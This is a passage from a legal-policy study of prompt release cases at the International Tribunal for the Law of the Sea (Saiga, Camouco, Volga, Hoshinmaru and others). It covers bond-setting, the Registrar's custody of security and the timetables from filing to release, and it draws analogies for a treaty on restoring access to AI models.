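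The majority's best defence is that a detaining state's own label for the offence cannot be conclusive. If it were, a state that wanted to keep a foreign trawler could charge the master with smuggling the fuel in its tanks instead of illegal fishing. Mensah accepted that judges may look behind the official reasons when they plainly contradict the facts or there is clear evidence of bad faith. Wolfrum and Yamamoto would have allowed this only in very exceptional cases. But bad faith is hard to prove in three weeks when the detaining state holds most of the documents.

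The bond also limits the damage from a mistaken release, so one could argue that the detaining state needs less protection from error. Anderson answered that this works only when the likely punishment is financial. Smuggling can carry a prison sentence (Guinea's penal code provided for five to ten years), and a cash bond is a poor substitute for a defendant who faces prison. Courts often refuse bail to suspected smugglers because they may not return for trial.

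Treves had noticed that, on the dissenters' view, a ship seized under a law that the coastal state had no right to apply could be worse off than a proven poacher. Wolfrum and Yamamoto replied that the flag state could start an arbitration over the legality of the arrest and ask the Tribunal for provisional measures in the meantime. The judges could then order release just as quickly, even without a bond. The International Court of Justice had used an interim order this way in 1979, when it ordered Iran to release the American hostages in Tehran before ruling on the merits.

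The *Saiga* case soon allowed a rough test of the claim about speed. Prompt release had taken three weeks, and provisional measures took eight, from Saint Vincent's request on 13 January 1998 to the Tribunal's order on 11 March. The comparison is not quite fair, because before the order the ship had left Conakry, on 28 February, and the two governments had changed the basis of the case.

On balance, the dissenters have the better legal argument. The text of Article 113 supports them, as does the fact that nothing comes after a release judgment. They were also right about the charges. The majority was right to worry about labels, but it could have addressed this by asking, on ordinary proof, which law the officers had really been enforcing. On the evidence before it, the answer was probably customs law, and Saint Vincent would then have lost under Article 73, a harsh result for the crew.

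Outside commentators held similar views. *The M/V Saiga* (1999), a comment in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, called the dissents persuasive and regretted the split. *A Prompt but Controversial Decision for Prompt Release*, a comment in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, praised the Tribunal's speed and said it had made the new court credible, at least in that respect.

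### The second case

The Tribunal's ruling was "without prejudice" to the case in Guinea's own courts. On 17 December 1997, 13 days after the ruling, a court in Conakry convicted the master of contraband, fraud and tax evasion. It fined him more than 15 billion Guinean francs and ordered the confiscation of the ship and cargo as a guarantee for payment. An appeal court upheld the judgment and added a suspended prison sentence of six months. None of these offences concerned fishing, and the Tribunal's view that the arrest could be seen as a fisheries measure did not bind either court.

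Saint Vincent began an arbitration on 22 December, claiming that the whole operation had been illegal. In February 1998 the two governments agreed to move the dispute to the Tribunal. In March the Tribunal issued provisional measures ordering Guinea not to take or enforce any measures against the ship, its master and crew, or its owners over the incident. The case then slowed to the pace of ordinary litigation. ITLOS's *The M/V "SAIGA" (No.2) Case (Saint Vincent and the Grenadines v. Guinea)* (1999) lists two written pleadings from each side, three of the four with extended deadlines, followed by 18 public sittings and seven witnesses in March 1999. The release case had needed two days of argument and two witnesses.

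The Tribunal gave its judgment on 1 July 1999, just over 18 months after Saint Vincent started the arbitration. It held by 18 votes to 2 that Guinea had violated Saint Vincent's rights. Guinea had applied its customs laws to parts of its economic zone. Within that zone, the Convention lets a coastal state enforce such laws only in the contiguous zone and on artificial islands and installations. The arrest, the master's conviction and the confiscation of the cargo therefore all breached the Convention. Guinea argued that it needed the revenue, but the judges replied that extending its customs laws out to sea was not the only way to protect it.

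The pursuit was also unlawful, because the patrol boats gave no signal to stop before it began and later interrupted it. The Tribunal also considered the shooting, which the first judgment had not addressed. The *Saiga* was heavily laden, low in the water and capable of only 10 knots, so the officers could have boarded it without much difficulty. Instead they fired live ammunition at it without the required warnings, and kept firing after boarding, although the crew did not resist. ITLOS's *Tribunal Awards US $2,123,357 as Compensation for Arrest and Detention of Vessel* (1999) records an award, with interest, for the detention of the master and crew, the gunshot injuries, the cargo and the damage to the ship.

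The result partly supports both sides of the 1997 argument. The majority had suspected that a customs arrest would turn out to be illegal, and the Tribunal found that it was. But to reach that conclusion, the Tribunal had to treat the case as one about customs law, as the dissenters had done all along. Mensah, Anderson, Wolfrum and most of the other dissenters joined the majority this time. The two votes against came from Judge Ndiaye, who had also dissented in 1997, and Judge Warioba, who had voted for the release that year. Both objected mainly that the ship had not been validly registered when Guinea arrested it, according to *The M/V "Saiga" (No.2) (Saint Vincent and the Grenadines v. Guinea)* (2000), another American case report.

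The judges again declined to decide whether coastal states may regulate refuelling in their economic zones. Several gave their own views, which ranged from treating refuelling as a use of the sea open to all states to requiring the coastal state's agreement. They had 18 months and full argument this time, but could still decide the case without answering the question that had badly divided them in the earlier three-week proceeding.

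### When the label is the dispute

Judges can answer the release question quickly when both sides agree on what kind of arrest took place. In the *Grand Prince* case, France said from the start that it had arrested a boat for illegal fishing, so nobody had to work out which law the navy had been enforcing. In the *Saiga* case, the two sides disagreed, and the judges met their deadline only by accepting a plausible classification of the arrest without the proof they would normally have wanted.

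The same trouble could arise with AI access if the treaty contains the security exception that provider states are likely to want. The loss of access should be fairly easy to prove, since the service either responds or does not. But the provider would then say the suspension was a security measure, much as Guinea said its arrest was a customs measure. The judges would have to examine the reasons for a decision that the provider might refuse to discuss. This could easily take as long as the second *Saiga* case, and the merits stage of the *Heroic Idun* case took longer.

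Drafters could avoid this by making the loss of access sufficient for release, whatever the reason, and leaving the provider's justification and any compensation to a slower case. Provider states would resist, because even a justified suspension would then trigger a release. If they insist on a security exception, the treaty should at least state who must prove that it applies and how strong the proof must be. The Convention sets no standard of proof for prompt release, so the Tribunal had to settle one in its first case, in 1997, while a crew was still detained in Conakry.

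## How the bond is set, and who holds it

When a prompt release case succeeds, the judges set the amount and form of the bond, and the owner must post it before the ship is freed. In the decade after the *Saiga* judgment, the Tribunal set bonds in five more cases, each time cutting the detaining state's figure by 42 to 75 percent. It has never adopted a formula. It explains fairly well why each demand was too high, but much less well why the new figure was right.

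### What the bond replaces

A bond has to give the detaining state the same security as the ship it replaces. If a detained ship is worth 4 million francs, the state can raise at most 4 million by selling it, however large the fines. A bond of 4 million therefore leaves the state about as secure as before, and the state no longer has to guard and berth the ship. If the bond is only 2 million, an owner who expects to lose the case can sail away, forfeit the 2 million and keep a ship worth twice as much.

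Money also holds its value better than a detained ship does. In December 2004 the *Juno Trader*, a refrigerated cargo ship that Guinea-Bissau had held since late September, still had nearly 1,200 tonnes of frozen fish aboard. ITLOS's *"Juno Trader" (Judgment)* (2004) records the flag state's complaint that the ship had become a floating cold store costing nearly US$3,600 a day to run, and that the fish might by then be worthless. Guinea-Bissau claimed the cargo as its own, so it was losing too.

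### From a list of factors to a figure

In *The "Camouco" Case* (2000), about a Panamanian longliner that France had arrested off the Crozet Islands, ITLOS first listed the factors for judging whether a bond is reasonable. The list covers the gravity of the alleged offences, the penalties that the detaining state has imposed or could impose, the value of the ship and the seized cargo, and the amount and form of the bond that the state demanded.

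The form of the bond matters because cash is much harder for an owner to provide than a bank guarantee. The French court required 20 million francs in cash, by certified cheque or by bank draft, so the owner would have had to find the whole sum. With a guarantee, a bank commits to pay if a court later requires it, and the owner typically pays a fee and puts up some collateral. The Tribunal ordered a guarantee unless the two governments agreed on something else, and it has accepted guarantees in every later case.

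France argued that the possible fines alone justified a bond of 20 million francs. The master faced a fine of up to 5 million, and French law allowed a fine of up to five times as much on the company that owned the ship, but nobody had charged the company. The French authorities valued the ship at 20 million francs without producing evidence, while an expert for Panama put the cost of replacing it at about 3.7 million, which France did not challenge. France had also seized and sold the catch, which it valued at 380,000 francs.

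The judges held that 20 million was unreasonable and set the bond at 8 million, without showing a calculation. They gave little more explanation than the court in Réunion, which had told the owner that it did not have to account for how it arrived at 20 million. The ship's replacement value and the master's maximum fine add up to about 8.7 million, so the new bond is close to what France stood to lose. Four judges voted to release the ship but against the amount of the bond.

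Nine months later the same local court had to set a bond for the *Monte Confurco*, a longliner registered in the Seychelles. The frigate that had caught the *Camouco* had found this ship near the Kerguelen Islands with 158 tonnes of toothfish aboard. In its order, the court closely repeated the Tribunal's factors but set the bond at 56.4 million francs, nearly three times the *Camouco* figure, so the factors had evidently not constrained it much.

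Most of that sum came from one provision of French law, which added 500,000 francs to the maximum fine for every tonne of illegal catch beyond the first two. For 158 tonnes, the maximum came to 79 million. The court asked for 1 million to secure the master's appearance, 400,000 for damages, and 55 million to cover fines and the confiscation of the ship, which it valued at 15 million. The Tribunal inferred that the court had treated about half the catch as illegal.

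In *"Monte Confurco" (Judgment)*, from December 2000, the ITLOS judges cut the bond to 18 million and refined their approach. They said that the list of factors was not complete and that no factor would have a fixed weight. They were guided by the balance between the two states' interests, and said a bond should not be "excessive and unrelated to the gravity of the alleged offences". They would treat the detaining state's laws and court decisions as relevant facts.

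The judges also examined the facts as far as setting the bond required, and questioned the French court's presumption that a ship found in the zone without having given notice had caught all its fish there. A scientist testifying for France thought at least some of the fish must have come from inside the zone. The judges accepted this was possible, but found no adequate basis for assuming that all of the catch, or even a substantial part of it, had come from there. Estimates of the ship's value ran from about $346,000 to 15 million francs (roughly $2 million). The judges accepted the Seychelles' figure, which matched the ship's 1999 sale price.

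The judges then counted the fish France had seized, worth 9 million francs, as half of the security. France had argued that the seizure was a matter for separate proceedings, but the judges treated it as part of the same case. The owner had to guarantee only the other 9 million, which was 16 percent of the French court's demand, and France could call on the guarantee only if the money from the fish was not enough.

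In *Juno Trader*, the tribunal added that the assessment must be objective and that the bond must not be out of proportion to the offence. But the judges measure the gravity of an offence mainly by the penalties under the detaining state's own law, so a state can justify higher bonds by raising its maximum fines. The *Hoshinmaru* judgment limited this somewhat in 2007.

### The *Hoshinmaru*, item by item

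On 1 June 2007, Russian inspectors boarded the *Hoshinmaru*, a Japanese driftnet boat, off the Kamchatka Peninsula. Its Russian licence covered 101.8 tonnes of sockeye salmon and 161.8 tonnes of cheaper chum salmon. The inspectors found sockeye under a layer of chum in two of the holds. They accused the master of recording about 20 tonnes of sockeye as chum, according to ITLOS's *The "Hoshinmaru" Case* (2007).

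Japan asked Russia three times in the first half of June to release the ship on a reasonable bond. Russia named an amount only on 13 July, a week after Japan had applied to the Tribunal, and blamed the delay on the master and owner. It then argued that naming a bond had ended the case. The judges disagreed, because Japan could still contest the amount. Russia first asked for 25 million roubles, made up of five items, and reduced this to 22 million during the hearing after revising its estimate of the ship's value.

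| Item | Roubles | Russia's basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the master | 500,000 | Maximum fine under the criminal code |
| Fine on the owner | 2,001,364 | Three times the value of the misreported fish, at 33.25 roubles a kilo |
| Damage to fish stocks | 7,927,500 | 1,250 roubles for each of 6,342 fish |
| Costs of the proceedings | 240,000 | Code on administrative offences |
| The ship | 11,350,000 | Revised valuation |

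Some of these figures look generous to Russia. The judgment quotes the part of the criminal code under which Russia charged the master, which provides for a fine of 100,000 to 300,000 roubles, or one to two years' income. The damages claim also valued each salmon at 1,250 roubles, though the same fish were elsewhere priced at 33.25 roubles a kilo, or about 105 roubles for an average fish.

Japan objected mainly to including the ship's value in the bond. The alleged offence was a false record of fish that the licence allowed the *Hoshinmaru* to catch, so Japan thought that confiscation was unlikely and that 8 million roubles was the most Russia could reasonably ask. Russia replied that the sockeye would have left its waters without being counted against the total allowable catch, and called this a classic case of illegal fishing.

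The judges took a middle position. Unlike the ships in earlier cases, this one had a valid licence, and Russia and Japan had been cooperating to manage the salmon. But they did not accept that the offence was minor or purely technical, because a state cannot manage its fish stocks without accurate catch reports. They held that Russia should not have based the bond on the maximum penalties or, in these circumstances, on confiscation of the ship. They unanimously set the bond at 10 million roubles, or about $392,000 according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in Case No 14* (2007).

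The judgment does not explain how the judges got from those reasons to that number. Russia's items other than the ship add up to about 10.7 million roubles, so the judges seem to have left out the ship and rounded down. If so, they gave little effect to their objection to maximum penalties, because 10 million roubles is still 94 percent of Russia's own total for the other items.

Leaving out the ship's value mattered most, since it made up about half of the demand. In the *Volga* case five years earlier, the judges had accepted the ship's full value. The two results are consistent if the test is whether confiscation is a realistic outcome. Australia had accused the *Volga*'s officers of fishing without any licence, and under Australian law a foreign boat used for that offence is forfeited to the state.

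Russia also argued that Japan had already accepted its method. Russian officials had described the method at meetings of the two countries' fisheries commission, and according to Russia, Japan had not objected. The judges refused to treat silence as consent, but added that an agreed procedure for setting bonds could build confidence and prevent disputes, especially between states with a long history of dealing with each other over fish.

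That advice is probably more useful to the drafters of an AI access treaty than the list of factors. If a recipient state must post security before it receives escrowed weights, the treaty can fix the amount, or a method for calculating it, long before any cutoff, so that the judges have one less question to answer in the few weeks they have to rule.

### Tracking devices, owners' names and good behaviour

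Australia's terms for releasing the *Volga* raised the question of whether a state can ask for anything besides security for the penalties. In July 2002 the Australian Fisheries Management Authority told lawyers for the ship's owner, the Russian company Olbers, that it wanted A$3,332,500. ITLOS's *The "Volga" Case* (2002) breaks this down into A$1,920,000 for the ship with its fuel and gear, A$412,500 for possible fines on crew members, and A$1 million to guarantee the ship's conduct until the Australian proceedings ended.

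The ship also had to carry a vessel monitoring system, which reports its position to the authorities. The owner had to disclose who ultimately owned the ship, who the directors and managers were, and who insured and financed it. The owner's lawyers called these two conditions unreasonable and offered A$500,000.

Australia based its case on the Patagonian toothfish, which illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean had seriously depleted. It said the tracking device was necessary to stop the ship from poaching again after its release, and that the A$1 million would give the owner a reason to obey Australian law and the Antarctic conservation rules in the meantime. It justified asking for the names by arguing that a bond is a significant transaction and that it was entitled to know who the other party was. The request was understandable so soon after the *Grand Prince* case, in which France did not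 know who the actual owners were.

Russia answered that the Convention allows only financial conditions, and the Tribunal agreed. Article 73 refers to a "bond or other security" without the word "financial", but Articles 220, 226 and 292 all refer to financial security, and the judges read Article 73 the same way. They noted that the Convention is explicit when it allows other conditions, as Article 226 does for ships that threaten the marine environment. They added that the procedure was meant to free ships in return for a security that a court could assess in financial terms, and that other conditions would defeat that purpose.

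Because the A$1 million was money, the judges rejected it for a different reason. They held that Article 73 deals with violations that the coastal state alleges have already happened, so a payment to prevent future ones, which Australia itself called a "good behaviour bond", was not a bond under that article. They did not decide whether a coastal state could impose such requirements under its general powers over fish in its zone.

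They also dropped the A$412,500 for fines, because the crew members concerned had left Australia on bail. That left the A$1,920,000 for the ship, which they accepted in full. The vote was 19 to 2.

Both dissenting judges would have allowed the bond to include non-financial conditions. Anderson, who had also dissented in the *Camouco* and *Monte Confurco* cases, disagreed with the majority only on this point and otherwise saw positive trends in the Tribunal's decisions. Ivan Shearer, a law professor whom Australia had chosen to sit as a judge in the case, went further. He would have dismissed Russia's application and upheld both the amount and the terms of the bond, and he thought the majority had given the facts too little weight (Shearer, 2002, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer*).

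The majority has the better reading of the text, particularly given the contrast with Article 226. But the result is odd given how the crew were treated. A week before the judgment, the Supreme Court of Western Australia let three Spanish crew members go home on bail, provided they gave their passports to the Australian embassy in Madrid and reported there every month. Russia protested that Article 73 did not permit these conditions either. The judges said they did not need to address this. Anderson called the ship's security a "bail bond", and courts commonly attach conditions about conduct to bail.

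Such conditions would probably matter more than the money in an AI access treaty. A provider state will want the recipient to keep the weights secure and use them only to replace the lost service, and a payment would do little to repair a leak. The *Volga* judgment suggests that judges will not read these conditions into a clause that mentions only a bond or other security, so the treaty would have to list them. A closed list would also prevent the provider from adding conditions on the day of the cutoff.

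### Whether the bonds are too low

The table compares the five bonds with what each side asked for. All the amounts come from the judgments.

| Ship | Detaining state's figure | Flag state's or owner's figure | Bond ordered | Ordered as share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Camouco* (2000) | 20 million francs | 950,000 francs | 8 million francs | 40% |
| *Monte Confurco* (2000) | 56.4 million francs | 2.2 million francs | 18 million francs | 32% |
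| *Volga* (2002) | A$3,332,500 | A$500,000 | A$1,920,000 | 58% |
| *Juno Trader* (2004) | €1,227,214 | No bond | €308,770 | 25% |
| *Hoshinmaru* (2007) | 22 million roubles | 8 million roubles | 10 million roubles | 45% |

The rows treat seized catch differently, so they are not entirely comparable. The *Monte Confurco* total includes the 9 million francs' worth of fish that France already held. Australia also held A$1.93 million from the sale of the *Volga*'s catch, but the judges kept this separate from the bond. If they had counted it as they did in *Monte Confurco*, the total would have been about A$3.85 million.

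Guinea-Bissau had not asked for a bond before the *Juno Trader* case began, and did not respond when the owner's insurer offered a €50,000 guarantee. It proposed an amount only during the proceedings, in case it lost. That amount was hard to defend because the country's fisheries authorities had fined the ship only €175,398, after choosing the lighter of two possible offences. The bond the tribunal ordered includes €8,770 that the owner had already paid as a fine on the master.

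The percentages follow no obvious rule, so a detaining state cannot simply inflate its demand to allow for a standard discount. But the two sides also can't easily predict what the judges would order, which makes it harder to settle without them.

Critics say that the Tribunal's approach, particularly in the *Volga* judgment, makes it harder for coastal states to control illegal fishing. The figures in that case give them some support, since the *Volga*'s catch sold for slightly more than the security for the ship, its fuel and its gear. An owner who lands one such catch undetected can afford to lose the next bond, and may come to treat bonds as a routine business expense.

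In purely financial terms, however, the *Volga* bond was not low. Australia would hold the full value of the ship, the money from the catch, and A$245,000 in bail from the three crew members, who faced combined fines of at most A$1.1 million. If its courts had imposed every available penalty, Australia could have been left about A$855,000 short, but keeping the ship would not have covered that gap, because the ship would have been forfeited anyway. Australia worried that the *Volga* would be used for poaching again, which a larger payment for past offences would not have prevented.

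The critics have a stronger point about the *Monte Confurco*. In theory, a French court could have fined the ship's master 79 million francs, but the Tribunal left France with security for only 18 million. The Seychelles answered that French courts did not impose such high penalties in practice. If that is right, a bond at the maximum would have made the owner put up money for a fine that was never likely. If the Tribunal sets bonds closer to the probable penalty, some will be too small, and the detaining state bears that risk.

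### A neutral custodian

Until 2009, the detaining state held the bond unless both sides agreed otherwise. The owner had to give a large sum, or a guarantee for one, to the authorities holding the ship, then trust them to release the ship and, after local court proceedings that could take years, to return whatever the courts did not award. In the *Camouco* case, Panama asked the Tribunal to hold the guarantee and deliver it to France in exchange for the ship. The judges refused because their Rules required France's agreement.

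The Tribunal changed this on 17 March 2009. Under the amended Article 113, if the parties do not agree, the judges decide whether the bond goes to the detaining state or to the Registrar, so the detaining state can no longer veto custody by the Registrar. According to ITLOS's *Rules of the Tribunal Amended* (2009), the change was meant to make prompt release decisions easier to carry out.

On the same day the Tribunal issued detailed instructions, ITLOS's *Guidelines Concerning the Posting of a Bond or Other Financial Security* (2009). The flag state, or someone it has authorised in writing, can post the security in three forms, subject to the judgment:

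- a bank transfer into a special interest-bearing account, at a bank that the Registrar chooses;
- a bank guarantee;
- a letter of undertaking from a P&I club, a mutual association that insures shipowners against liabilities.

The terms of the security must identify the ship, its port of registration, the party that asked for the security, the authority that would receive the money, and the bank or club that backs it. They must state the maximum amount payable and record that the security is given in return for the release of the ship and crew under the Tribunal's judgment. They must also allow a demand for payment only after a final decision by the detaining state's competent authority. If something is missing, the Registrar returns the security for correction. The Registrar notifies the detaining state as soon as the security arrives, so the state cannot say it is still waiting for the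 bond.

To collect, the detaining state sends a signed written demand with a certified copy of the final judgment, award or decision. The Registrar forwards a copy of the demand to whoever posted the security and promptly pays the detaining state the amount the decision requires. If the security is a guarantee or a club's letter, the Registrar hands over the document with a statement of the amount due, and the bank or club pays. Any surplus cash goes back to the party that requested the security, typically the owner. The party that posted the bond covers the costs.

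This arrangement is already an escrow in which a document triggers release. The Registrar does not decide whether the master was poaching or whether the fine was fair. The documentary trigger predates the 2009 rules. Under the *Camouco* judgment, the bank already had to pay on receiving a written demand and a certified copy of a final judgment or an agreement between the parties. The 2009 rules gave the judges the power to place the security with a neutral holder.

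The Guidelines leave some problems unsolved. The party that posted the bond receives a copy of the demand but has no stated right to contest it. The Guidelines don't explain how the Registrar should establish that a judgment is final if the owner says an appeal is pending. They also don't set a date for returning the security if the local case stalls and is never decided.

A weight escrow could also make release depend on a document, but the document would have to come from a different source. In a ship case, it comes from the authorities of the state that will receive the money, which is tolerable because those authorities would have decided the penalty anyway. A provider state would be unlikely to let the recipient's courts certify that a cutoff had taken place, and the recipient would not accept certification by the provider's courts. The document would therefore have to be an order from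 the tribunal hearing the case. The custodian's job could then be as limited as the Registrar's, checking that the order is genuine and releasing what it specifies. Both governments would have less reason to pressure a custodian that has no discretion.

All five bonds in the table predate the Tribunal's rule change allowing the Registrar to hold the security, and there appears to be no public record of a case in which the Registrar has done so. The rules are useful as a drafting model, but they provide no evidence of how quickly a detaining state would release a ship once a neutral party held the money.

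## From filing to judgment to release: the timetable and the record

The Tribunal's Rules set a deadline for every stage of a prompt release case up to the judgment, but none for releasing the ship afterwards. The judges ruled within 31 days of receiving the application in all eight cases they decided between 1997 and 2007. The time from judgment to release varied more. One ship left port ten days after the judgment, and another waited 86 days while lawyers and officials argued over a bank guarantee.

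### The clock

Each side gets one written statement, and the flag state's is the application itself. Under Article 111 of the Rules, which ITLOS last amended in March 2021, the application must briefly set out the facts and the legal grounds. The facts include when and where the detention took place, where the ship and crew are now, information bearing on the ship's value, and any bond the detaining state has demanded. The Registrar immediately sends a copy to the detaining state, which may file a response no later than 96 hours before the hearing. The rest of the case is oral, though the judges can ask for more information at any time.

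Article 112 gives these applications priority over all the Tribunal's other cases. If a request for provisional measures is also pending, the judges must deal with both without delay. The president or the judges set the earliest possible hearing date within 15 days, counting from the first working day after the application arrives. Each side normally has one day to present its evidence and arguments. The judges must read out their judgment within 14 days after the hearing ends.

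Suppose an application arrives on a Wednesday. The count starts on Thursday, so the hearing must open by the fifteenth day after filing. If it opens that day and ends on the sixteenth, the judgment is due by the thirtieth. If the application arrives on a Friday, the count starts on Monday and the judgment is due by the thirty-second day. A public holiday or a longer hearing can add a few more days.

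Ordinary cases at the Tribunal take much longer than prompt release cases. When one government picks a judge to sit in an ordinary case, for example, the other can have up to 30 days just to comment on the choice.

A smaller bench, the Chamber of Summary Procedure, can also hear prompt release cases. It consists of the Tribunal's president and vice-president and three other judges, whom the Tribunal selects every year. Under the Rules, it hears a case only if the flag state requests this in its application and the detaining state agrees within five days of receiving notice. The chamber issued none of the eight judgments and appears never to have decided any case.

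States probably haven't used the five-judge chamber because both sides must agree to it. A detaining state has little reason to help the other side get a quicker ruling, and the flag state would not gain much because Article 112 sets no shorter deadlines for the chamber. Five judges might agree on a text sooner than 21, but the full Tribunal has met its deadlines anyway.

### Why the judges gave everyone more time

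The original limits were tighter. The judges adopted their Rules on 28 October 1997, the day Guinea arrested the *Saiga*. Those Rules required a hearing within ten days of the application and a judgment within ten days of the hearing's end. The detaining state could file its response as late as 24 hours before the hearing. With a two-day hearing, the judgment was due within 21 days of the application.

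The *Saiga* application arrived on 13 November, 16 days after the judges had adopted the Rules, and the president fixed the hearing that same day for 21 November. The judges first discussed the case in private on the 20th, before they had any written response from Guinea. The hearing opened the next day, but Guinea asked for more time and the judges postponed the rest until the 27th. Guinea faxed its response on the 26th, according to ITLOS's *Digest of Jurisprudence* (2016), so Saint Vincent had about a day to read it. The judges made up the lost time by ruling six days after the hearing instead of ten.

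The two French cases in 2000 needed no postponement, but they were just as rushed. ITLOS's *The "Camouco" Case (Panama v. France), Prompt Release* shows that France responded two days before the hearing. ITLOS's *The "Monte Confurco" Case (Seychelles v. France), Prompt Release* shows that in the next case France responded the day before the hearing, and the judges held their initial deliberations the same day. Both hearings opened on the tenth day after filing, and both judgments came on the tenth day after the hearing closed, so the judges used all the time the Rules allowed. The first three cases each took exactly 21 days.

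On 15 March 2001 the Tribunal replaced these limits with the present ones. ITLOS's *Two Articles of the Rules of the Tribunal Amended* (2001) attributes the change to experience with the earlier cases. The Tribunal wanted to give the detaining state slightly more time to prepare its response, the flag state more time to study it before the hearing, and the judges more time to deliberate and write the judgment.

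The extra time is modest. If a case arrives early in the week and takes the maximum time allowed, the detaining state now has about 11 days to respond instead of nine. The flag state has four days to consider the response instead of one, and the judges have 14 days to finish the judgment instead of 10.

The amendment took effect immediately. The Tribunal announced it on 21 March, the day it received the application for the *Grand Prince*. It decided that case in 30 days, the maximum the new limits allowed for an application received on a Wednesday and heard over two days.

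### Nine applications in ten years

The case list in ITLOS's *Document search* shows nine prompt release applications filed by flag states between 1997 and 2007. The table lists the time the judges took separately from the time each ship then waited for release.

| Ship | Detained | Filed | Judgment | Filing to judgment | Bond posted | Released | Judgment to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
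| *Saiga* | 28 Oct 1997 | 13 Nov 1997 | 4 Dec 1997 | 21 days | 10 Dec 1997 (disputed) | 28 Feb 1998 | 86 days |
| *Camouco* | 28 Sept 1999 | 17 Jan 2000 | 7 Feb 2000 | 21 days | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Monte Confurco* | 8 Nov 2000 | 27 Nov 2000 | 18 Dec 2000 | 21 days | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Grand Prince* | 26 Dec 2000 | 21 Mar 2001 | 20 Apr 2001 | 30 days | None ordered | Not ordered | – |
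| *Chaisiri Reefer 2* | 2001 | July 2001 | None (settled) | – | – | – | – |
| *Volga* | Feb 2002 | 2 Dec 2002 | 23 Dec 2002 | 21 days | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Juno Trader* | Late Sept 2004 | 18 Nov 2004 | 18 Dec 2004 | 30 days | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Hoshinmaru* | 1 June 2007 | 6 July 2007 | 6 Aug 2007 | 31 days | 15 Aug 2007 | 16 Aug 2007 | 10 days |
| *Tomimaru* | 31 Oct 2006 | 6 July 2007 | 6 Aug 2007 | 31 days | None ordered | Not ordered | – |

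The judges usually took most of the time available to them, but the *Volga* case was an exception. The application arrived in early December 2002, and the Rules allowed a judgment as late as 1 January 2003. The judges ruled on 23 December, as quickly as they had under the old limits.

Most ships were detained for longer before the application than the Tribunal then took to decide it. The exceptions were the *Saiga* and the *Monte Confurco*, whose applications were filed 16 and 19 days after the arrest. Russia applied for the release of the *Volga* about ten months after Australia seized it. The *Tomimaru*, a Japanese fishing boat, had been held in Russia for more than eight months before the application. Its crew were detained from 31 October 2006 until the end of March 2007, according to *New cases for the ITLOS*, an International Law Observer blog post about the two Japanese applications.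 The month a case spends in court is therefore a poor guide to how long a crew can be away from home.

One case ended without a ruling. Panama applied for the release of the *Chaisiri Reefer 2* from Yemen in July 2001, and the two governments settled before the hearing. Under the Rules, the president can close a case when the parties say they have settled, without convening the other judges. The deadline may have encouraged the settlement, since Yemen would otherwise have had to defend the detention in Hamburg within about two weeks. But one settlement can't show how often the threat of a case frees a ship, and the Tribunal's list doesn't include ships released because their owners threatened to file.

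### Eighty-six days in Conakry

On 4 December 1997 the Tribunal ordered Guinea to release the *Saiga* once Saint Vincent had posted security of $400,000. The judgment did not prescribe the wording of the guarantee. Credit Suisse issued one on 10 December, and Saint Vincent's London lawyers sent it to Hartmut von Brevern, a Hamburg barrister who represented Guinea. He received it the next day, with a letter in which the lawyers said they expected the ship and crew to be released that day.

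Von Brevern instead faxed the guarantee to Guinea's justice minister and asked for instructions, according to his account in ITLOS's *Verbatim Record* (1998) of a hearing the following February. He told the judges that he had never accepted a bank guarantee without checking it, and that a guarantee is a contract that both sides must agree to.

He objected to the central sentence, in which the bank promised to pay what "a final judgment of a court" found due to Guinea on the claims behind the ship's detention. The sentence did not identify who would owe the money or require the court to be Guinean, and a "claim" might not include a fine. He also objected that an introductory clause suggested Guinea might have to return the oil it had unloaded, and that the document did not establish which courts would settle a dispute about the guarantee. He asked for a French version and proposed new wording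 on 12 December, but said Saint Vincent did not respond positively.

Some of these points were fair, because a bank that does not want to pay will look for such gaps. But they were drafting points, and two lawyers in regular contact could probably have settled them within days. Instead, von Brevern waited until 6 January for his government's instructions, which came in a letter dated 24 December. The letter made four more demands: that two introductory passages be altered or removed, that an expiry date in the French version be corrected, and that the bank's two signatories be shown to have authority to sign. Guinea's finance minister accepted a new text only on 16 February, 68 days after the first guarantee.

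Guinea's prosecutor had already formally charged the master on 10 December, the same day Credit Suisse issued its guarantee. The summons also named Saint Vincent and the Grenadines as civilly liable, according to the country's *Request for the Prescription of Provisional Measures* (1998). Saint Vincent put the master's fine at about $15 million and feared that Guinea would try to collect it by seizing other ships under the Saint Vincent flag. Von Brevern replied that the Guinean courts had sentenced only the master, and that he had no means to pay.

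Guinea's appeal court upheld the conviction on 3 February. Two weeks later, the finance minister accepted the guarantee but made a new demand, saying Guinea would release the *Saiga* immediately if Credit Suisse paid the $400,000. The bank refused, arguing that no judgment was final while Saint Vincent's international case was pending. Von Brevern told the judges that this refusal proved the guarantee had been unreasonable.

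Guinea was probably right about the word "final". The Tribunal does not hear appeals from Guinean courts, and a guarantee that paid out only after years of international litigation would be poor security. But Guinea had the order of events wrong, because the Tribunal had required it to release the ship when Saint Vincent posted the security. Whether the bank later had to pay was a separate question. Guinea should have made up its mind about the guarantee in December, almost two months before it had a final judgment of its own to enforce.

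Saint Vincent said that the idle tanker cost almost as much to run as its hire rate of $4,250 a day. At the full rate, the 80-day delay between the first guarantee and the release would have cost $340,000, slightly less than the security. Thirteen of the crew had left Guinea by 14 December, but the master and six others stayed in Conakry until the ship was released, according to *The M/V "Saiga" (No.2) (Saint Vincent and the Grenadines v. Guinea) Judgment* (2000), an American case report.

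Saint Vincent had no quick way to enforce the judgment, because the Rules have no procedure for reporting that a ship is still in port. It went back to the Tribunal in January and asked for provisional measures, first among them the ship's release. Guinea answered that Saint Vincent should have asked the judges to interpret the word "reasonable" in the judgment.

The two sides argued the request on 23 and 24 February, and Guinea released the *Saiga* on 28 February, while the judges were still preparing their order. The ship reached Dakar by 4 March. ITLOS's *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1998) records that both governments described the release as carrying out the December judgment, so the judges no longer needed to order it. ITLOS headlined its announcement *Guinea Complies with Judgment of the Tribunal* (1998).

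The timing suggests that the second case led to the release, although relations had also improved by then. On 20 February, the two governments had agreed, with help from the Tribunal's president, to submit the whole dispute to the Tribunal. In the later merits case, Saint Vincent complained that the late release breached the Convention. The Tribunal found for Guinea on this point, but according to the American case report, this was probably no more than a moral victory, because Guinea still had to pay for the whole period of detention.

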